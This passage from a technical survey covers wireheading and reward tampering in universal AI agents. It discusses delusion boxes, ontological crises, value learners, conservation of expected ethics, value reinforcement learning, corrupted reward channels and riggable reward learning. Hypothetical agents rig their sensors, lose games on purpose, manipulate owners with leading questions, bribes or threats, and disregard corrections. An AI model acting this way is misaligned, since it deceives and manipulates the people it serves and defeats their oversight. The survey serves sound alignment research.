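If the letter arrives in 90 per cent of the state sequences that fit the receipt, weighted by probability, the receipt is worth 0.9. The agent has learned this figure from experience, so the designer didn't need to know it.

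The same formula handles the household robot that tapes a photo of a spotless room over its camera. The robot's model takes the taping into account as a past action, so it predicts that the camera will keep showing the photo whatever the floor looks like. If a neglected floor has a 5 per cent chance of being clean, the formula gives the deception a value of 0.05.

Hibbard sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau's results, because their self-deluding agents had utility functions that depended only on observations, while his agents' also depend on actions. He adds that his agents have a reason to keep observing. Suppose one of two rooms, chosen at random, gets dirty each night, and a robot has enough battery to clean only one. A robot that can see always cleans the right room, while one with a covered camera succeeds half the time. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a deterministic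 environment. If the rooms got dirty alternately, a robot that had learned the pattern could clean the right one without seeing, so it would have no reason to protect its camera, though it would gain nothing by covering it.

Writing $u_0$ is difficult because the model does not exist until the agent has learned it, so the designer cannot point to the part that represents the letter. Hibbard's 2012 paper says that the designer must start with specifications, which the agent then matches to structures in its learned model. These specifications are prior assumptions about the environment. Hibbard accepts that the method will fail in environments that don't meet them, but expects it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world.

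### Mennen's formula

In 2012, Alex Mennen proposed a variant that keeps all of AIXI's hypotheses. Everything that happens depends on the program that the world runs on and on the agent's actions, so he made utility a function of those two things. AIXI's formula already contains a sum over programs, but the reward bracket stands outside it. Mennen moved the bracket inside and replaced it with a utility function $u$:

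$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \; \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 \ldots o_m} u(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

As before, $U$ is the universal computer and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$. AIXI's reward is the same for all programs that output the same percepts. Mennen's $u$ can give 1 to a program in which the letter arrives and 0 to one in which the courier loses it, even if the robot can never tell whether the letter arrived.

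Heinisch pointed out that a function of histories can produce the same behaviour. The designer only has to give each history the average

$$u'(h) = \frac{\sum_q u(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}},$$

with both sums over the programs that fit $h$. Wyeth and Hutter likewise say that their utility functions over histories cover the proposals of Mennen and Hibbard. The practical difference is in who does the inference. To write down $u'$, the designer would have to compute the universal mixture, which is the denominator. Heinisch also observed that when a program can approximate $u$ from below, dividing by the mixture generally destroys this property. She tentatively preferred functions of the environment for that reason.

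Her own version scored environments as probability rules for percepts, and Mennen objected to the change. A program determines its entire internal history, including events that never affect its output, but a rule for percepts can leave those events out. If the "lost" and "delivered" programs give every percept the same probability, they define the same rule, so a utility function over rules must assign them the same utility.

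### Goals that reward delusion

Heinisch tried to prove that an agent with a well-specified utility function over environments never builds a delusion box. She imagined designers who assign high utility to actions they think will save a damsel in distress, and an agent that instead saves a princess in the video game Super Mario. To rule this out, her proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which some action builds a delusion box and given that action a utility of 0 there. The agent will then take the action only if it does some real good in other environments. The conclusion follows from this assumption, but satisfying the assumption is the difficult part of the problem.

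Mennen thought the problem was easier, because AIXI considers both the program in which a woman is saved and the program that merely imitates its output, so the agent knows the difference as well as anyone could. This is true of the agent's beliefs, but the utility function still has to detect a rescue when a program contains one. If it can, the designer doesn't need a separate list of delusion boxes, because a fake rescue doesn't count.

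Even a function that scores states of the world can reward delusion if the designer chooses it badly. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, divide each state $s$ into two parts. One is the inner state $\check s$, such as the position on a chessboard. The other is a function $d_s$ that describes what the agent's sensors do to the reward on its way in. If utility depends only on $\check s$, the sensors drop out of the calculation, and the agent's expected utility becomes

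$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check s} B(\check s \mid a)\,u(\check s),$$

where $B(\check s \mid a)$ is its probability of reaching $\check s$ by taking the action $a$. Tampering with the sensors gains it nothing.

But suppose $u'$ correctly scores a chess game as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and we define $u(s) = d_s(u'(s))$. This is a function of the state, because the state includes the sensors. An agent that loses the game and rigs its sensors to report 1 gets a utility of $d_s(-1) = 1$, the same as for winning. The agent is pursuing reward again, although its designer gave it a goal about the world.

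Few designers would write this function on purpose, but it matters more for an agent that chooses among many candidate utility functions, because it agrees with every reward the agent receives, genuine or not. Everitt and Hutter note that its prior weight may be too small to influence the agent. They also report that Hibbard, in private communication, considered his model-based functions different in spirit from functions of the inner state, though they think a similar argument defends both.

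Their tentative remedy is to use utility functions that the sensors can barely affect. If changing $d_s$ never alters the utility of a state by more than $\varepsilon$, then delusion can add at most $\varepsilon$ to the value of an action, and the agent will prefer an action that involves no delusion if it is better by more than $\varepsilon$. To build such functions, they write the state as a string of bits, apply one scoring rule to every window of $k$ neighbouring bits, and add up the scores. For example, if a state has a million bits, each window has 100 bits and scores range from 0 to 1, then sensors that occupy 200 adjacent bits overlap 299 windows. Tampering with them can change the total score by at most 0.03 per cent of its maximum.

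This construction assumes that the sensors take up little of the state and that the designer cares about all parts of the world about equally. It also fits poorly with some moral concerns that connect distant places. For example, one window would have to contain both a promise to a dying man and the letter on his daughter's doormat across town. The construction also assumes that the agent's memory is laid out like the world, with neighbouring places in neighbouring bits, but nothing in AIXI makes its hypotheses take this form. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether these assumptions are plausible and whether anyone needs the construction.

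### Two programs and one diamond

The layout of a program also causes a problem for Mennen's formula. Suppose a designer wants a robot to make diamonds with a press, and writes a $u$ that searches each program's memory for crystals in which carbon atoms are bonded to four other carbon atoms. The designer also wants to save electricity, so $u$ is 1 if the press has produced such a crystal, 0.4 if the electricity meter shows that the press was left off, and 0 otherwise. The meter's readings appear in every program's output.

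Two programs fit everything the robot has seen. Program A keeps a list of atoms and calculates what the robot's instruments will show. Program B has no atoms and computes only how objects look, weigh and scratch. The two programs give the same probability to every percept, whatever the robot does. If A is two bits shorter, its weight is 0.8 and B's is 0.2, so

$$V(\text{press}) = 0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 0 = 0.8 > 0.4,$$

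and the robot makes diamonds. On a universal computer where B is two bits shorter, the press is worth 0.2 and the robot switches it off.

Evidence would soon outweigh a difference of a few bits under ordinary uncertainty, but it never can here because each observation multiplies both weights by the same factor. The robot's behavior therefore depends permanently on a programming language that the designer may have chosen for convenience.

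Arguably, B does contain diamonds, since an object that passes every test for being a diamond is one. On this view, the designer should have written a $u$ that identifies diamonds by their behaviour instead of searching for a particular format. But $u$ should not give the same score to all programs that produce the same percepts, because a letter may arrive in one and be lost in another, and the designer wants those outcomes scored differently. So $u$ must respond to differences in what happens in the world while ignoring differences in how programs describe it. Nobody has given a general test that distinguishes the two for arbitrary programs.

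Everitt and Hutter list this as an open problem for their own agent. They call it "ontology identification", a term they take from the AI researcher Nate Soares. It means identifying which parts of a learned model represent the things the goal is about. They consider the problem especially hard when the designer cannot read the agent's representation of the world, as with a neural network, or when the goal is as vague as making people happy.

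### When the agent replaces its model

A designer could try to avoid the problem by initially giving the agent a readable model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) explains why this solution may fail when the agent changes its model. Suppose an agent uses classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designer has defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics. Its new model may not refer to atoms, in which case the old definition no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan. AIXI avoids it by valuing only percepts, which stay the same under every theory. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward is only a proxy for them.

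He proposes a way to translate the goal when the old and new models both have finitely many hidden states. Let $u_0$ be the utility function on the old model's states. He looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average of $u_0$ under that distribution.

To find $\phi$, de Blanc also introduces a map back from old states to new ones, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. For each action $x$, the matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and $A$ gives the probabilities of the observations in each state. A good pair of maps makes

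$$\phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi \approx T_1^x \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_0\,\phi \approx A_1,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. The first condition means that one can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate back, and get about the right answer. The method measures all the mismatches by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the maps with the smallest total. The names of the states play no part.

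De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best result of ten searches from random starting points matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second position with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. Only the right end gets a utility of 1, so the agent still goes there.

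This is an easy case because the agent can see the right end, so a utility function over observations would also have worked after the change. If the agent's goal had been the old second position, the translation would give 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle one, which is less obviously right. De Blanc describes the product of the two maps as close to the identity in both directions. But in one direction, an agent that starts in the middle of the five positions returns there with a probability of only 0.276. Mapping five positions to four and back unavoidably loses some information, in this case about the middle position.

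For a universal agent, the designer would have to translate a utility function from one readable model into every other hypothesis before switching the agent on. De Blanc discusses such advance translation, but calls his method ad hoc and intractable for large models. The method also leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes and new sensors. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

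Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* instead proposes having simulated people inside the learned model rate the model's possible futures. The designer doesn't have to define a diamond, because the simulated people know what one is. But the agent must still find those people in the model, and a program that predicts speech without simulating a speaker might give the same answers as they would.

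### When no hypothesis is true

Mennen's formula assumes that one of the programs is the real world. A critic objected that the world is at least as complex as the agent it contains, so no program could simulate a world with AIXI in it. The mixture would still predict percepts about as well as any computable method. But the formula would apply $u$ only to approximations that remain in the mixture because they predict percepts well, never to the true state of the world.

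An approximation can predict the percepts well and still be badly wrong about everything else. For example, a program might simulate the robot's house in detail and treat the rest of the city as a source of random noises at the window. If it predicts the percepts well enough, it keeps its weight, even though a $u$ that counts living people would count none outside the house. AIXI in its usual form does not have this weakness because it observes the quantity it values, so any mistake about that quantity eventually leads to a failed prediction. If the goal is about unseen things, a mistake about them may never be corrected this way. The designer could require similar programs to receive similar utilities, but as the critic pointed out, the difficult part is defining similarity.

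### When expected utility has no value

A separate danger comes from programs that contain enormous amounts of what the designer values. Suppose a program is identical to Program A except for a hidden table that gains a trillion carbon crystals whenever the robot raises its left arm. The table never affects a percept, so no observation can refute it. If the table takes 30 extra bits to specify, the program has about a billionth of A's weight. With weights scaled so that A has weight 1, this program alone adds about 930 crystals to the expected value of raising the arm once, under a $u$ that counts crystals. The robot therefore keeps raising its arm and ignores the press.

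de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows how far this goes for utility functions of percepts. His agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower bound that a program can compute. If its utility function is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. The agent then cannot use it to choose between policies.

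The proof uses a function $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints. $B$ is not computable, and for any computable function $f$, $B(n)$ is greater than $f(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. For each $n$, there is an environment that agrees with the agent's whole history so far, runs the program that prints $B(n)$, and then supplies percepts worth at least that much. A computable function $f$ bounds how improbable these environments are, in the sense that the $n$th has a probability of at least $1/f(n)$. Whenever $B(n) \geq f(n)$, its contribution to expected utility is therefore at least

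$$B(n)\cdot\frac{1}{f(n)} \;\geq\; 1.$$

This happens infinitely often, so the sum cannot converge. More experience doesn't help, because the construction can start again from any history.

De Blanc says the most questionable assumption in his paper may be that utility depends on percepts, which he compares to caring about your perception of your family and not about your family. He notes that the theorem does not cover other utility functions, but might extend to some. It does extend to Mennen's formula when utility is a count of crystals, because a program can run the same calculation and put $B(n)$ crystals in its hidden table. A finite lifetime prevents this for Heinisch's utility function over histories, but not for the crystal count, because infinitely many programs fit each history.

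De Blanc considers several ways to make expected utilities converge. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility function could be incomputable. For example, the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence has no upper limit but has a finite expected value. The simplest remedy is to bound the utility function. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already concluded, in a similar setting, that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. Mennen assumes a bounded $u$ throughout. Wyeth and Hutter derive the bound from continuity, because a continuous function of histories is bounded when there are finitely many actions and percepts.

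A bound has a moral drawback, since it forces the designer to value additional goods less and less. If saving $n$ lives has a utility of $n/(n+1000)$, the first thousand lives add 0.5 and the second thousand only about 0.17. A bound also solves only part of the problem with hidden tables. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a program with a billionth of the weight can shift expected utility by no more than about a billionth. The robot therefore stops waving its arm. But Programs A and B differ by only two bits, so bounding the utility function does not change the choice between the press and the electricity meter.

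## Can the agent learn its utility function without distorting the evidence?

Bounding a utility function does not tell a designer what to put in it. In the 2011 paper that introduced the observation-utility maximiser, Dewey also described an agent that can start without knowing the answer. The designer gives it a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for judging from experience which of them is right. Dewey called this agent a value learner. It follows the policy $\pi$ that maximises

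$$\sum_{h} \xi^{\pi}(h) \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\,u(h),$$

where $h$ runs over complete histories, $\xi^{\pi}(h)$ is the probability of $h$ if the agent follows $\pi$, and $P(u \mid h)$ is the probability that $u$ is the right utility function given everything in $h$. The agent scores each future by the utility functions that this future would make probable, even if it favours different ones today.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains the reason with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The drone doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the goals "go to the home" and "go to the workplace". It can find out where the customer is, but checking reduces its utility by 0.1. If it doesn't check, its expected utility is 0.5. If it checks, it ends up with a history in which one goal has probability 1 and the drone has achieved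 it, so its expected utility is 0.9. A drone that judged both futures by its current 50/50 mixture of the goals would value either destination at 0.5, so checking would only lower its expected utility to 0.4.

### What the designer still has to supply

All the moral content is in the rule $P(u \mid h)$. Experience alone cannot tell the agent that its owner's words are evidence about values and a parrot's are not, or how much a frown should count against a smile. The forum post also points out that the inner sum depends only on the history, so one can write

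$$U(h) = \sum_u P(u \mid h)\,u(h)$$

and treat the value learner as an observation-utility maximiser with the fixed utility function $U$. The agent will maximise $U$ by any means available, and one of these is to bring about evidence for a goal that is easy to satisfy.

Suppose the rule gives probability 1 to whichever goal a household robot's owner names on Sunday evening. The candidates are a clean house, at which the robot can score 0.6, and a full kettle, at which it can score 1. Left alone, the owner would name the house, so the robot gains 0.4 by getting them to name the kettle. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists ways an agent could do this: asking when people are tired, asking leading questions, using ambiguous words, bribing or threatening someone, or taking over the channel and sending itself the answer. The forum post suggests a quick test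 for such designs, which is to ask whether pressing a button that rewrites human brains would raise the agent's expected utility, as it would for this robot.

### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's main example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, but it can first ask which goal is right, and the answer would remove its uncertainty.

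If the agent asks, its utility will be 1 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is three deaths, each of which counts for half, for a total of 1.5. A value learner therefore asks. But designers can easily remove this reason to ask by replacing $P(u \mid h)$ with the probability of $u$ given only the present evidence and the next action. That probability stays at 0.5 for both goals even in futures where the agent has heard the answer, so the cake it would then bake counts for 0.5 and the three deaths for 1.5. Asking is now worth only 1, the average of the two, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong notes that Dewey's paper mixes the two versions because it doesn't distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent.

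The correct formula still leaves a problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, because it would lead the agent to bake one cake. Not asking is worth 1.5, because the rule gives each goal a weight of 0.5 until somebody gives the answer. The agent therefore deliberately avoids asking and causes three deaths. If cakes were the easier option, it would go to some trouble to hear the answer.

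Armstrong's remedy copies a property of ordinary beliefs. If someone expects to believe something tomorrow, they should believe it today, so the average of a Bayesian's possible future probabilities always equals the present one. He requires the same for values. For every utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u) \text{ after } a\big] = P(u).$$

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn, since a question may move a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but before asking, the agent must consider both results equally likely. An agent that knows the answer would be "cake" must already be certain that cake is right.

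An agent that uses one joint belief about facts and values satisfies the condition automatically, as long as its actions don't affect which values are right. Dewey's agent predicts the answer with the universal mixture, which learns from experience, but interprets the answer with a rule that the designer wrote beforehand. It may violate the condition because nothing ensures that the two are consistent.

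Armstrong found that the condition is too weak. Suppose one of cake and death is easy to make and the other is hard, and the agent will learn which is which before it acts. It can make three of the easy thing or one of the hard thing. Without further information it makes three of the easy thing, for an expected utility of 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source would tell it that the right goal is the hard one. It would then make one of the hard thing, for a utility of 1, so it avoids the source. The agent still satisfies the condition, because cake and death are equally likely to be the hard one and hearing the statement therefore leaves the average probability of each goal at 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact, including "cake is easy". The agent then gains nothing by avoiding the source, because its values already take the statement into account.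 He admits that he doesn't know how to build such an agent and that the stronger condition may be too strict to be useful.

### Value reinforcement learning

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter turned the principle into a restriction on what an agent may do. In their model, a principal (a person or program) knows the true utility function $u^*$. The agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. The principal sees the state and gives the true reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent sees only the observed reward $r$, which may differ from $\check r$ if the agent's sensors are rigged.

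The agent has two belief distributions. $B$ covers events, with $B(s \mid a)$ the probability that an action leads to a state and $B(r \mid s)$ the probability of observing a reward there. $C$ covers values. It gives each candidate utility function a prior probability $C(u)$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the candidates that give $s$ the utility $r$. After observing $r$ in $s$, the agent discards every candidate with $u(s) \neq r$ and rescales the rest. The value of an action is

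$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\,\Big[\sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s, r)\Big].$$

Without a restriction, this agent is a reward maximiser. Every candidate that remains after the update gives $s$ the utility $r$, so the last sum equals $r$, and $V(a)$ is the expected observed reward.

Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only consistency-preserving actions. An action qualifies if, for every state it might lead to and every reward,

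$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

The reward the agent expects its sensors to report must match the reward it expects the principal's values to assign. Rigging the sensors usually breaks this match, because the agent can then be certain of the report while it remains uncertain about the principal's values. The agent compares two of its own beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list the ways of rigging a sensor.

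The proof that this removes the incentive takes two steps. For any allowed action, the average probability of $u$ after the reward arrives is

$$C(u) \sum_r \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}\,C(r \mid s,u) = C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s,u) = C(u).$$

The restriction lets $B(r \mid s)$ cancel against $C(r \mid s)$, and what remains sums to $C(u)$ because each candidate assigns exactly one utility to $s$. This is conservation of expected ethics. Substituting it into the value formula gives

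$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\,u(s),$$

from which the observed reward has disappeared. The agent ranks its allowed actions by the states they lead to, so it gains nothing by changing what its sensors report.

### The chess example

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that can reach a neutral position or lose the game, and can set its reward sensor however it likes. It considers two utility functions:

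| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The unrestricted agent loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to report 1. Only $u_2$ assigns utility 1 to a lost game, so the report raises the probability of $u_2$ from 1/3 to 1. The agent therefore values this action at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

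The restricted agent is not allowed to lose with this rigged sensor, because it would be certain to observe 1, while $C$ gives that reward a probability of only 1/3. It is allowed to lose with an honest sensor, but then the lost game is worth $\tfrac23 \cdot (-1) + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = -\tfrac13$, so it prefers the neutral position.

Some rigging remains possible. In the neutral position both utility functions give 0, so a sensor that always reports 0 matches the agent's expectations, and the agent has no reason to install or avoid it. Everitt and Hutter claim that the agent may also use this sensor in the lost game, along with one that swaps 1 and −1, but their own definition rules out both. No candidate utility function gives a lost game 0, and the swapped sensor would report 1 with probability 2/3, whereas $C$ gives that report probability 1/3. This error makes the restriction look weaker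 than it is but doesn't affect the theorem.

The paper also reports a small experiment with 20 states, made by combining five inner states with four sensor settings (honest, sign reversed, always −3 and always 3). It used seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state whose sensor reported 3. The restricted agent worked out $C$ accurately from two states that the experimenters knew to be honest, then chose among its allowed actions. Under most experimental settings, the only allowed states had honest sensors. The agent could move to any state and had a correct model of every sensor, so the experiment shows that the algebra works in code but not that an agent could learn such a model.

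### What the proof leaves open

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. A learning agent takes many actions, and its beliefs about values should change as it learns. Everitt and Hutter expect the restricted agent to welcome such changes, because its formula uses the probabilities the agent will have after the reward arrives, but they don't prove this for a sequence of decisions.

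The two beliefs must also agree wherever the sensors are accurate. The designer can derive $C$ from $B$ using a few states where the sensors are known to be accurate. Each such state gives one equation per reward level, so ten candidates and seven levels require at least two states. This works for a finite list of candidates, but Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens if no prior over the list fits $B$ exactly. The designer could instead start from $C$ and specify how the sensors distort rewards in every state. Everitt and Hutter think this is too much to expect of a designer, and anyone who could do it could simply tell the agent to maximise the true reward.

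For universal agents, Everitt and Hutter suggest using one simplicity-weighted prior for $B$ and another for $C$. These might be consistent enough, but nobody has shown that they are. A universal agent also assigns some probability to almost any outcome, including its next action accidentally damaging its sensors. Since the restriction must hold in every state an action might lead to, it could rule out every action. They ask whether a condition that holds only on average would be enough.

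Removing the agent's incentive to rig its sensors does not prevent accidents or stop someone else from rigging them. Either event would mislead the agent, because it treats the observed reward as the true one when it learns. Everitt and Hutter argue that delusion usually takes deliberate effort and is therefore unlikely without an incentive.

### When the agent cannot tell which rewards are false

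The restricted agent knows what its sensors will report in each state. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents without this knowledge. Each state has a true reward and an observed one, both between 0 and 1, and the two may differ because of a bug, a misjudgement or tampering. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum observed reward. The paper measures an agent by its regret, how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

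Without assumptions about the errors, no agent can do well. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which each true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the errors hide the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both and so behaves the same way. If it collects a total of $G$ in $t$ steps in the first world, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the first world. The best possible total in the mirror world is then $t - m$, and the agent's two regrets add up to

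$$(M - G) + \big((t - m) - (t - G)\big) = M - m.$$

At least one of them is therefore $(M-m)/2$ or more. Applying this bound to the world where $M - m$ is largest proves the no-free-lunch theorem that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Whether the robot stands in the shower or bakes cakes, the reward it gets for doing so may be the false one.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that at most $q$ states have false rewards, many states have high true rewards, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. In some environments of this kind, both have a worst-case average regret of $1 - 1/|S|$ per step, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With 25 states, this is 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. The second agent has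 no incentive to inflate its reward, but it has to decide which observed value is the best sign of a high true reward, and a state with a false reward may show that value.

This result limits what value learning can achieve from rewards alone. An agent that aims to maximize the true reward may still stay in the shower indefinitely, because its only evidence about the shower comes from standing in it.

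### Evidence from elsewhere

The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in another state. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, at most one of which gives false information. Suppose the agent is told in both states that the first has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. If this were wrong, both states would be giving false information, so it must be right. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes only the reward of the state it is in, 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1.

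The general result requires that, for each state, the agent can learn about it either from somewhere its designers have made safe or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number that can be wrong. With $q = 3$, seven sources are enough, because at least four of them, a majority, must be right. If the agent can also get from any state to any other, the average regret of an agent that treats rewards as evidence falls to zero.

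Careful human evaluations in a laboratory might satisfy the first condition, and the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what they think of its showers. Stories might satisfy the second, because people can tell them almost anywhere and about any situation. Watching what people do is less reliable, because their actions mostly reveal the value of states they can reach from where they are. Everitt and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of evidence is probably safest.

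The majority vote works only if the errors depend on where the agent is. If all the stories share a prejudice, or the evaluator makes the same mistake everywhere, the sources agree on the wrong answer. The theorem also assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake, whereas AIXI's environments include traps like Hutter's "hell".

Where the agent cannot cross-check, the paper suggests choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of choosing the state with the highest. This technique, called quantilisation, works if good states greatly outnumber false ones. In a grid world with one false tile, a standard learning program observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.01, while a quantilising agent earned about 0.77.

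### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways an agent may distort what it learns. Its example is a child who adopts whichever career a parent recommends. The child gets a reward of 10 if the career is banking and 1 if it is medicine, because succeeding in banking is easier.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then determine the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the agent's actions change the reward function it can expect to learn. A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it is considering. For example, if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because doing so yields 9 and asking the father yields only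 1.

A process is unriggable if no policy changes the expected reward function, which is close to conservation of expected ethics. For example, if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, it makes no difference on average whom the child asks. But the child's choice still settles the matter whenever the parents would disagree. A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if

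$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

for every reward function $R$ and history $h$. Here the environment $\mu$ determines which reward functions are right, and the history is only evidence about the environment. If the parents always agree, the process meets this condition, because asking either of them reveals the same fact.

A game of chess shows why the difference matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to get the reward if the other side wins instead. Rewarding a win for white and rewarding a win for black each keep a probability of 0.5, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

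Armstrong and colleagues prove that, with a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The counterpart also has the same optimal behaviour, so the chess agent's counterpart would still lose on purpose. It would be pursuing mixtures such as one and a half times one reward function minus half of the other, which the proof assigns to environments to make the expected reward functions match. An uninfluenceable process therefore protects the designer's values only if the designer has made the reward function depend on the right facts.

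For a universal agent, this means specifying $P(R \mid \mu)$ for every program in the mixture. If the right goal is what a parent would recommend, the designer has to find the parent in each program, which is the ontology identification problem again. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that "asking" and "parent" need definitions but set this problem aside.

### Learning the intended reward directly

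The 2019 paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues returns to many of the problems in Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report and states the assumptions behind each remedy. It describes two ways to build an uninfluenceable learner. One is direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the reward function that its user intends, and treats instructions, ratings and corrections as evidence about that function. By definition, the agent cannot change what the user intends, so it has no reason to falsify the evidence and would affect it only to make it more informative.

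This conclusion depends on assumptions like those Everitt and colleagues made for agents that score futures by their current reward function. The user's data must be private and carry no information about how the world will develop, and the intended reward must not depend on the data.

The designer also has to supply a prior over intended reward functions and a likelihood, the probability of each piece of data given the intended reward function and the agent's situation. The agent cannot learn the likelihood from experience because it never observes the intended reward. Suppose the household robot considers a clean house and a full kettle equally likely to be the intended goal, and under its likelihood the owner's message names the right goal 90 per cent of the time. The robot accidentally overwrites the message with "kettle". The probability that the kettle is the goal stays at 0.5 if the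 likelihood accounts for overwriting, but rises to 0.9 if it doesn't. The robot had no motive to overwrite the message, since its model didn't predict which goal the new message would name. If it separately learned to predict messages, it could foresee the result of overwriting and would again have a motive to do it.

An agent with a correct likelihood can still learn in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues point out that it might forcefully interrogate the user for more information, or ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative.

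### Learning what people would have said

The second approach uses a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an agent told to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the goal is the function someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent cannot influence it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, changing the contents does not change the goal. The forum post on Dewey's agent suggests a similar remedy, in which the agent predicts how its values will change using a model that leaves out its own influence on them.

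In general, the designer picks a harmless policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ and any learning process, riggable or not. The agent then pursues the reward function that the process would have produced under $\pi_{\text{safe}}$:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_{\text{safe}}, \mu)\,P(R \mid h).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so the process is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid world based on the career example. The agent loses 0.1 per move, and an agent that has asked neither parent values each career at half its reward. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The standard agent asks neither and heads for the banker's money, which it values at 4.9, but it gets a true reward of −0.1. The counterfactual agent bases its values on the answer it would get under a safe policy of going straight to the mother. It predicts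 her answer, goes to the stethoscope without asking, and gets 0.9. In another version, each parent is equally likely to give either answer. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The experimenters stipulated that the mother's answer is correct, and by that measure the standard agent earns 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

The counterfactual approach doesn't need a likelihood for the user's data, but the agent has to predict a world that never happens. Everitt and colleagues state that the agent can learn to do this if the causes of the user's decisions are stable, learnable and the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The calculation may also require a lot of computation. The earlier assumptions about the reward function still apply.

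A counterfactual agent may also disregard a genuine correction that the user would not have made under $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. Suppose a robot's cleaning fluid makes the owner's cat ill, and the owner tells the robot to stop using it. If the safe policy is to stand still, the robot would never have used the fluid under that policy, and the owner would never have objected. The robot therefore has no reason to treat the objection as a change to its goal, unless the owner would have told it to care about the cat anyway. A related drawback, which Armstrong and colleagues accept, is that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle much of the process in advance to make it uninfluenceable.

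## Can the agent adopt the values of the people around it?

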